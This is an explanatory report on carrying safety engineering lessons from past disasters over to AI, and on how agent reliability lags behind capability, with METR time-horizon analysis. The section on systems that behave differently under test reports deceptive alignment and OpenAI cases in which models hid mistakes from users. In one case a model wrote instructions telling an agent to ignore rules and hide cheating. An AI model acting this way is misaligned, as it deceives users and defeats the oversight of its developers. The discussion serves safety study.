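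Uber also created an independent safety department and began a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. In May 2019 it expected the system to take four to five years, but at the end of 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. The NTSB had also recommended requiring companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to submit safety assessments to the federal road-safety regulator, which until then had only invited them to.

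### What a demonstration leaves out

Uber's test fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times. The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. In all that successful use, neither system had encountered the combination of events that later made it fail. A short demonstration is even weaker evidence of reliability, especially when the people giving it choose the task and setting.

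Reliability engineers have had a simple way to express this since the 1950s. If a machine fails at a constant average rate, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is:

chance of no failure = e^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *m* is the mean time between failures, in hours, and e is about 2.718. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of ground robots in search-and-rescue and military work and found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. The table applies the formula to both ends of that range.

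| Running time | No failure, if the mean is 6 hours | No failure, if the mean is 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 14% |

Either robot would almost certainly succeed in a ten-minute demonstration, but the less reliable one would usually fail during a working day. The formula is simplified, since real robots wear out and conditions are harsher in some places than others. Carlson and Murphy found that some robots failed because they were designed for too narrow a range of conditions, a flaw that a demonstration in a familiar setting would not reveal.

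In June 2015 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for disaster-response robots. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight, and many robots fell. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, a later review by Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, identified operators' mistakes as a major problem. Bainbridge's argument applied here too, since the robots still depended on remote operators to notice and correct problems.

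The contest was a hard test of research machines, so it is a poor guide to commercial robots ten years later, some of which now do regular work. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. It said the forearm failed most often. The same month another manufacturer, Agility Robotics, said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

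This is better evidence than a staged video, because the robots did useful work over many months. But both reports come from the manufacturers and describe narrow, repetitive jobs. The totals also cover only the work done, not how often the robots stopped or needed help, which a customer would need to know to estimate a failure rate.

### Was each lesson really known?

Past accidents often look easier to foresee than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Someone reading an accident report also knows the outcome, which the engineers did not know when they made their decisions.

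Documents written before an accident can help correct for this, especially if they named the hazard and a remedy and reached someone who could act.

The Therac-25 warnings meet this standard for the deaths in Texas. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and that November the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to add one. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, so that an operator could not press a key to continue. AECL did not add the device, and it still let operators continue after a fault up to three times, down from five.

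The full shutdown would probably have spared the first Tyler patient his second burst of radiation. The turntable device might not have prevented either Tyler overdose, because in both cases the beam was at the wrong setting. The objection that this is hindsight is stronger for the first accident, in Georgia, because nobody had yet reported an injury, although AECL did have the Therac-20's interlocks as an example.

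Uber had warnings from outside and inside the company. In 2017, the NTSB named the driver's overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a partially automated car. Uber removed the second operator the same year. Its records of phone use then showed that some of its staff were not watching the road. Managers could have restored the second operator or checked the cameras more often without knowing where or when a crash would occur.

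The Ariane 5 engineers had no comparable warning. Leveson and Turner's advice about reused software was general, and it appeared after the 1992 decision to leave the real guidance units out of the simulations. The Board acknowledged that such errors were not easy to detect. But the engineers knew that the new rocket would follow a different path, so even without hindsight they could have asked whether the old software's assumptions would still hold.

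Carlson and Murphy's figures also give robot buyers a good reason to ask for field data, but a factory cannot use those figures to predict which joint on a new robot will break.

Even a specific warning is one of many. The Ariane 5 reviewers dealt with thousands of potential problems, and on some days a therapist at one Therac-25 clinic saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions. AECL still should have prioritized the regulator's request for a position check on the Therac-25 because of the potential harm. The machine had already injured a patient, and only 11 were in use.

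## Do the lessons of safety engineering apply to machine learning?

Much of safety engineering applies to machine learning, because it concerns the people, procedures and equipment around a machine. Methods that calculate a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts work poorly, since a large model has no parts with known failure rates. People who accuse AI developers of ignoring older knowledge are mostly thinking of organisations, and those who call AI a special case are mostly thinking of the calculations, so the two sides are often arguing about different things.

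### Six lessons from older disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so unlike earlier technology that people must reinvent safety from scratch. The title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers were blaming drivers for dangers in their own designs. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases. Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn from other industries.

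| Lesson | Older example | How it appears in AI, according to Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger* | Developers take benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives override caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Firms talk of a race and sell trial versions as infrastructure |
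| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and add-on models for safety |
| Designers push responsibility onto operators | Uber's fatal crash in Arizona | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Boeing's mistake resembles the one behind the Ariane 5 failure. The company told regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already worked on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rising rates helped bring the bank down about two and a half years later.

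Five of these lessons are about how people in an organisation behave, so the novelty of AI is not a reason to dismiss them. A company that makes neural networks can suppress bad news just as a boiler manufacturer can.

The evidence has two weaknesses, though. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters and looked for the habits that preceded them, so they left out organisations that had the same habits but no disaster. They also blame the loss of the submarine *Scorpion* on a shortened overhaul, although the cause remains uncertain.

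### Safety beyond the model

Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that shows what it means to treat safety as a property of a system. The model was meant to find high-risk patients who needed more care, and it used the cost of each patient's care to measure how ill they were. But in the United States, Black patients spend less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

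Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $6,000, because the second has less access to doctors. A model that predicts both costs perfectly would pass any test of its predictions, but it would rank the second patient as healthier. The harm comes from combining an accurate forecast with unequal access to care and a decision to treat cost as need.

Developers could correct this by training the model to predict illness instead of cost. The example shows that work on models can help, but that developers have to look outside the model to find out what needs correcting.

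Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's work to AI more systematically. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) starts from her distinction between reliability and safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates this distinction with two uses of AI. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flight crews can handle the errors because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority.

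A related confusion involves "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that alignment is a requirement about what a system should do, while safety concerns the harm it may cause even when it does that. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety rule would forbid it to cross the lane line if doing so would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply.

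Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge safety without knowing how people will use a system. This goes too far, because some hazards depend very little on the setting. A model that gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon is dangerous wherever the public can reach it, and its developer cannot leave that problem to each customer.

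### A fault tree, step by step

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI breaks the assumptions of older safety methods. Engineers traditionally built a system to a precise specification, identified its hazards and then kept the design stable. Developers of a large language model train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then discover much of what it can do.

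Fault tree analysis, one of the older methods, traces how component failures combine to cause a system failure (*Fault Trees from Data*, 2019). The analyst puts the unwanted outcome at the top and works down to basic events, joining them with "gates". The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, while an AND gate requires all of them.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses such a tree for a medical model, with the wrong treatment of a patient at the top. In a simplified version with invented figures, a model recommends a treatment and a doctor checks it. The recommendation will be wrong if a network fault corrupts the data (1 case in 1,000) or if the model makes a mistake on good data (20 in 1,000). The doctor misses one wrong recommendation in ten.

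chance of a wrong recommendation = 1 − (0.999 × 0.98) ≈ 0.021

chance of a wrong treatment = 0.021 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021

About 2 patients in 1,000 would get the wrong treatment. The method works adequately here because the hospital has a definite task and three separate parts, and can measure the model's error rate on its own patients. Each step is harder with a general-purpose language model.

| What the analyst needs | The hospital's model | A general-purpose language model |
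|---|---|---|
| A specification that defines failure | Doctors can usually agree on a wrong treatment | People ask for countless different things, many with no agreed right answer |
| Separable parts | The network, the model and the doctor | Engineers cannot divide the model into parts with distinct, well-understood jobs |
| Known failure rates | A test on similar patients gives an estimate | The rate changes with the wording, the task, the connected tools and the version |

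Even the hospital's estimate of 2 wrong treatments per 1,000 cases depends on how often the model errs and how many of its mistakes the doctor catches. If the model errs in 80 of 1,000 cases at another hospital, wrong treatments there rise to about 8 in 1,000. If the doctor at the original hospital comes to trust the model and misses half its mistakes, wrong treatments rise to more than 10 in 1,000.

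The two figures may also be linked, because a visibly worse model might make the doctor check more carefully and so lead to fewer wrong treatments. That would contradict analysts' common assumption that an extra fault never repairs a system, which *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2022) makes when it builds fault trees from data. The same difficulty arises with any automation that people supervise, not only machine learning.

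### A failure-mode analysis, step by step

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts, asks how each could fail and what would follow, then scores each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The analyst then multiplies the three scores to get a risk number, which is used to decide which problem to tackle first.

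In the medical example, a network failure that corrupts the data scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. A hardware failure that spoils the model's prediction is more severe but rarer, and scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. The machine learning system as a whole has a high risk number, which the researchers would lower by adding a safeguard that must also fail before a patient is harmed. An AND gate represents this requirement in the fault tree.

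This is a sensible use of both methods, but it treats the model as a single part. To analyze the model's inner workings, an analyst would have to list the ways it can fail. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examined a safety standard for cars, argued that this is easy because any fault in a learned component results in an incorrect output for some input, as with most software. It concluded that the standard's advice on FMEA still applies.

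Listing "incorrect output" as the only failure is reasonable for a component with one narrow job, such as detecting pedestrians. For a general-purpose model, that entry would cover a wrong drug dose, a faulty line of code and a slander, so it would give engineers almost no help in deciding what to fix first. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests an adapted analysis that starts from the types of weakness found in learned models, then looks for their causes and for conditions that could make the safeguards less effective.

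Khlaaf wants AI developers to use safety engineering, but she agrees that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for finding the dangers in a model's behaviour. Both methods assume random hardware failures, so part of her objection predates machine learning and applied equally to the Therac-25.

Machine learning adds a further difficulty. Programmers can at least compare ordinary code with what they meant it to do, but a learned model's design, as Khlaaf puts it, determines how the model learns and not what it learns.

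### Systems that may behave differently under test

A boiler works the same way whether or not it is being inspected, so a pressure test is good evidence of its condition. Tests of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, may be less informative. The agent may reach its goal in a way its developers never intended, or behave well only in situations that resemble a test. Researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for the possibility that a model appears to follow its developers' aims during training and testing but would pursue different ones later.

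The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) covers six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026. Some of its models had concealed mistakes from users. During training, an unreleased model also produced unauthorised instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide cheating. OpenAI said these were individual cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Even so, they are a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its work.

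Engineers have dealt before with machines that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Measurements on the road exposed the difference. People had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. But a machine learning model might acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the model.

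The objection therefore weakens the evidence from successful tests more than it weakens safety engineering as a whole. If a component may misbehave in ways that tests do not reveal, engineers have more reason to limit the damage it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such limits. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments.

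Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile outsiders. An AI agent that works around its restrictions calls for both, because the system itself may be the adversary.

### Have AI researchers ignored safety engineering?

The charge of starting from scratch is too strong for two of the papers critics name. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, points readers to engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, groups its research problems by whether they help withstand, identify or reduce hazards. Kroll and colleagues nevertheless cite Hendrycks's paper as an example of the belief that traditional safety ideas will not work for AI.

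Dobbe's criticism of the 2016 paper is narrower and easier to defend. He says that it concentrates on the technical parts of an AI system, such as its objective and training data, and neglects how people use the system. The paper's main research problems do concern the learning system, and it has little about management, operators or regulators.

A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and others, quoted by Kroll and colleagues, concluded that the AI safety community had settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and did not engage with outside work. By contrast, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that every paper it surveyed on safety cases for advanced AI drew on older safety-critical fields in some form.

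The second finding partly follows from the choice of topic, because a researcher who writes about safety cases has already chosen a method borrowed from safety engineering. Counting how often AI safety papers in general cite safety engineering would be the direct test, but neither review does this.

It is easier to document AI developers borrowing carelessly from other fields than neglecting their lessons. In computer security, "red teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Khlaaf points out that AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which does little to test the organisation's defences. Someone who knows the original meaning could therefore place too much confidence in those defences.

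The International AI Safety Reports, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, include some ideas from safety engineering. The first full report, in January 2025, described system safety as a way to find and control hazards throughout a system's life, using engineering and management. But Dobbe notes that the executive summary omitted this, and that the glossary defined an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

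That November, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited several papers on safety cases. The team for the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), includes Shalaleh Rismani, who has published on hazard analysis with Dobbe, and John McDermid, who has co-written a paper on safety cases for AI. The two fields are clearly in contact, although a list of contributors does not show how much influence each of them had.

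### Safety cases at AI companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed it for the most advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

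Companies then began to adopt safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that Anthropic committed to writing an "affirmative case" on the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this commitment. Feakins and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases, and OpenAI said in 2026 that it had introduced them.

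A safety case has three layers: a claim the developer wants to show, evidence (usually test results), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for AI that supported the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. A model may fail hacking tests because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, and the argument has to rule out the second explanation.

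Their main complaint is that most safety cases for AI cover only whether a finished model is ready for release, based on tests that found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine also has to pass tests, such as withstanding bird strikes, but its safety case covers design decisions from the beginning and continues until the engine leaves service. OpenAI's account of its process partly matches this approach, since it describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Outsiders would need to see the safety arguments to judge how well the process works.

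Borrowing ideas second-hand has also caused mistakes. Feakins and colleagues trace one to a 2024 paper in which Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. An International AI Safety Report repeated the advice. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases.

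Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing them harms developers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers have long had a similar worry about "paper safety", their term for documents that merely approve a decision already made. Adopting safety cases, like adopting surgical checklists in Ontario, is poor evidence that practice has changed.

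Lee and colleagues raise a more practical problem. A hospital or government office may build its service on a company's model. If the company updates the model without notice, the safety case describes a system that no longer exists. They propose linking each claim in the safety case to current measurements, so that an update prompts a new review. They concede that traditional safety cases already deal with uncertainty, human operators and gradual change, but argue that AI differs in how much remains unknown after approval.

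### Which methods carry over

| Method | Does it apply to large models? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety staff, incident reviews, protection for people who report problems | Directly | They concern the organisation |
| Fail-safe design, safety margins and compartments | Directly, around the model | They limit harm whatever caused the failure |
| Error budgets | Directly for outages, less well for wrong answers | Staff may not notice a wrong answer |
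| Hazard analysis based on control | With changes | Nobody can fully inspect what the model has learned |
| Limits on operating conditions | With changes | A general-purpose model has no natural boundary |
| Safety cases | With changes | The system keeps changing after approval |
| FMEA | Around the model; inside it, with changes | It needs a useful list of failure types |
| Fault trees with calculated probabilities | Around the model if someone can measure its error rate; not inside it | A large model lacks separable parts with stable failure rates |
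| Proof that the design gives the right behaviour | Mostly not yet | The design does not determine what the model learns |

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects methods that do not depend on probabilities. A compartment stops damage from spreading, as when a company gives an AI agent access to one folder instead of its whole network. A fail-safe design returns to a harmless state when something goes wrong. OpenAI uses several layers of protection in case one fails, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that the layers may not fail independently. A monitoring model trained much like the model it watches may miss the same things.

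Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, the company can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Kroll and colleagues use error budgets to show that engineers can manage complex software that changes all the time. This is a good reply to the claim that constant change makes AI unmanageable, but outages are much easier to count than plausible wrong answers.

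Leveson's own hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks at control instead of component failure. Analysts map who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how an action could cause harm if the controller performed it wrongly, omitted it, mistimed it or stopped it too soon. The method doesn't require a failure rate. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies' current methods are less systematic than STPA, which could improve them.

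Dobbe applies the same theory of control to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an automated risk score. A controller needs a goal with safety limits, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of what it controls. The Dutch system could act against families, but it relied on illegitimate data, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation would do to people. An analyst could have spotted these gaps without understanding the algorithm. But Dobbe analyzed the case after the harm was public, so his work does not show that the method would have caught the problem in time.

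Kroll and colleagues also say it is still unclear whether Leveson's approach will work as well for AI. Her theory explains many accidents as a mismatch between a process and the controller's picture of it. Engineers can inspect that picture in ordinary control software and ask a human operator about it, but they cannot reliably do either with a large AI model. A cautious analyst would have to assume that the model could produce almost any output, and would have to put the necessary limits elsewhere in the system.

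Khlaaf's main remedy is to borrow the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions a self-driving car can handle. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. She proposes a similar description for AI systems, covering the application, the people involved, the points where data enters and leaves, the groups at risk and the assets to protect. Each intended use would have its own risk assessment.

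Limiting a model to specific uses would restore much of what fault trees and FMEA require. A model that only sorts insurance claims, for example, has a definite task and a measurable error rate. Enforcing the limits would be harder than in a car, where sensors can detect snow. A chatbot may have no reliable way to tell whether a question about medication comes from a novelist or a patient.

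## How far does AI reliability lag behind capability and use?

In repeated tests on the same tasks, AI agents have become much more accurate since 2024 but only slightly more consistent, and on some tasks they are no better than before at telling their successes from their failures. By those measures, reliability lags behind capability. The size of the lag is uncertain because researchers have little data on success rates above 80%, and official surveys of AI adoption do not measure how well the AI works.

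### Twelve measures of an agent's behaviour

Benchmarks usually run each task once, so their scores don't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. In *New Paper*, an essay about their own research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control to propose four dimensions of reliability and twelve measures.

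| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
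| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

"Safety" here covers only the harm an agent does while carrying out its task, which is narrower than the safety of a whole system in its setting.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

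Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then rewrote each instruction in five equivalent ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats in the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used another language model to check for broken rules.

The formula for consistency of outcomes is:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

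Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. If *p* is 0.8, the task scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and if *p* is 0.6, it scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, because the score doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. A system that solves the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while a system with an 80% chance of solving each task has the same average success rate but scores 0.36.

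Testing agents with only five attempts makes them look slightly better than they are, because all five results can match by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will score about 0.49 on average over five attempts, and one with a 60% rate will score about 0.23.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% when someone rephrases its instructions scores 0.75. The combined predictability score penalises confident mistakes, so an agent loses 0.81 points if it fails after being 90% sure it had succeeded, but only 0.09 if it was 30% sure.

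### Uneven progress

Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The separate measures moved quite differently from one another.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. Compliance with rules also improved, and each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Nearly all the models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when only the wording of the request changed.

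Outcome consistency remained low in every model. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task and does not always use the same one. Newer models were better at telling successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than earlier ones.

An agent can be well calibrated without that second ability. If it reviews code, says it is 70% confident in every review, and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its users cannot tell which reviews to check.

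The size of the lag depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues combined their measures. Their overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result twice, is one of three equal parts of the consistency score, so it makes up a ninth of the total. Whether the agent uses a similar amount of computing each time counts just as much. A hospital would probably weight these differently, and someone using an agent to brainstorm would not want the same ideas every time.

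The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average can conceal rare disasters. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks gets the same safety score under their formula, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation on 1%. This is a good reason, but leaving safety out also means that one of the clearest improvements, in following rules, doesn't raise the overall score.

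The researchers also used only two benchmarks, a small sample of what agents do, and tried only one set of supporting software on each. They turned off the setting that makes a model vary its wording at random where they could, so models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026.

Mistakes in a benchmark can also look like mistakes by an agent. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Accuracy and calibration were clearly better on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys probably do not explain why it is low.

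### How small errors add up

A small failure rate matters more in a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a 100-step job is about 37% (0.99^100).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 100 steps with 99% reliability, the agent can afford only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

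The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes. If the agent in the first row corrected nine out of ten, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes.

### A constant failure rate

Most evidence about how AI agents perform on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the agent can work. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

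Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, like a machine with a constant failure rate. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

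Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task an agent can complete with success rate *q*, set the chance of success equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5

By this formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last two columns show how long after the 50% horizon each of the other horizons would reach the same length. One column assumes that horizons double every seven months, as Ord did, and the other assumes every four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

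| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 10 minutes | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 1 minute | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

On this model, a company that needs 99% reliability on tasks of a given length has to wait two to four years after the press reports that AI can do them.

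Ord's formula predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter in METR's measurements. The gap between the two horizons was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 77 seconds |
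| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026. METR corrected an error in its analysis the following month, and its later estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. A third of that, about 4 hours, is still nearly four times the measured 80% horizon.

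### Why the failure rate is hard to read from the curve

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve raises *t*/*h* in the formula to a power *k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during a task if *k* is less than 1. Hamilton found that *k* was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

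With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 40 seconds, rather than ten minutes. But METR uses a third kind of curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

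*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length cannot reveal whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape as a falling rate. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. The agent will complete 56% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 31% for four-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 41%. Someone looking only at the averages would think its failure rate fell during each task.

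Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If some tasks are much harder than others, an agent's attempts at one task will tend to have the same result. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in the older set of records, the evidence was against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that could not be tested with the data. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

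Users can work around an agent that always fails on the same tasks, but not one that fails at random.

AI agents seem to fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose study Zhao summarises, calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. It was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which requires only one success. If every task of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, it would be four times shorter. Agents' results are therefore more repeatable than Ord's original model suggests, although their consistency is low by the standards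 of Rabanser and colleagues.

### METR's warnings about its own figures

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 but warned that the group's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that such models could not do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

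METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% figures are uncertain. Jonas Moss, whose work Zhao also summarises, found that accounting for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length changed the estimated 80% horizon about tenfold.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

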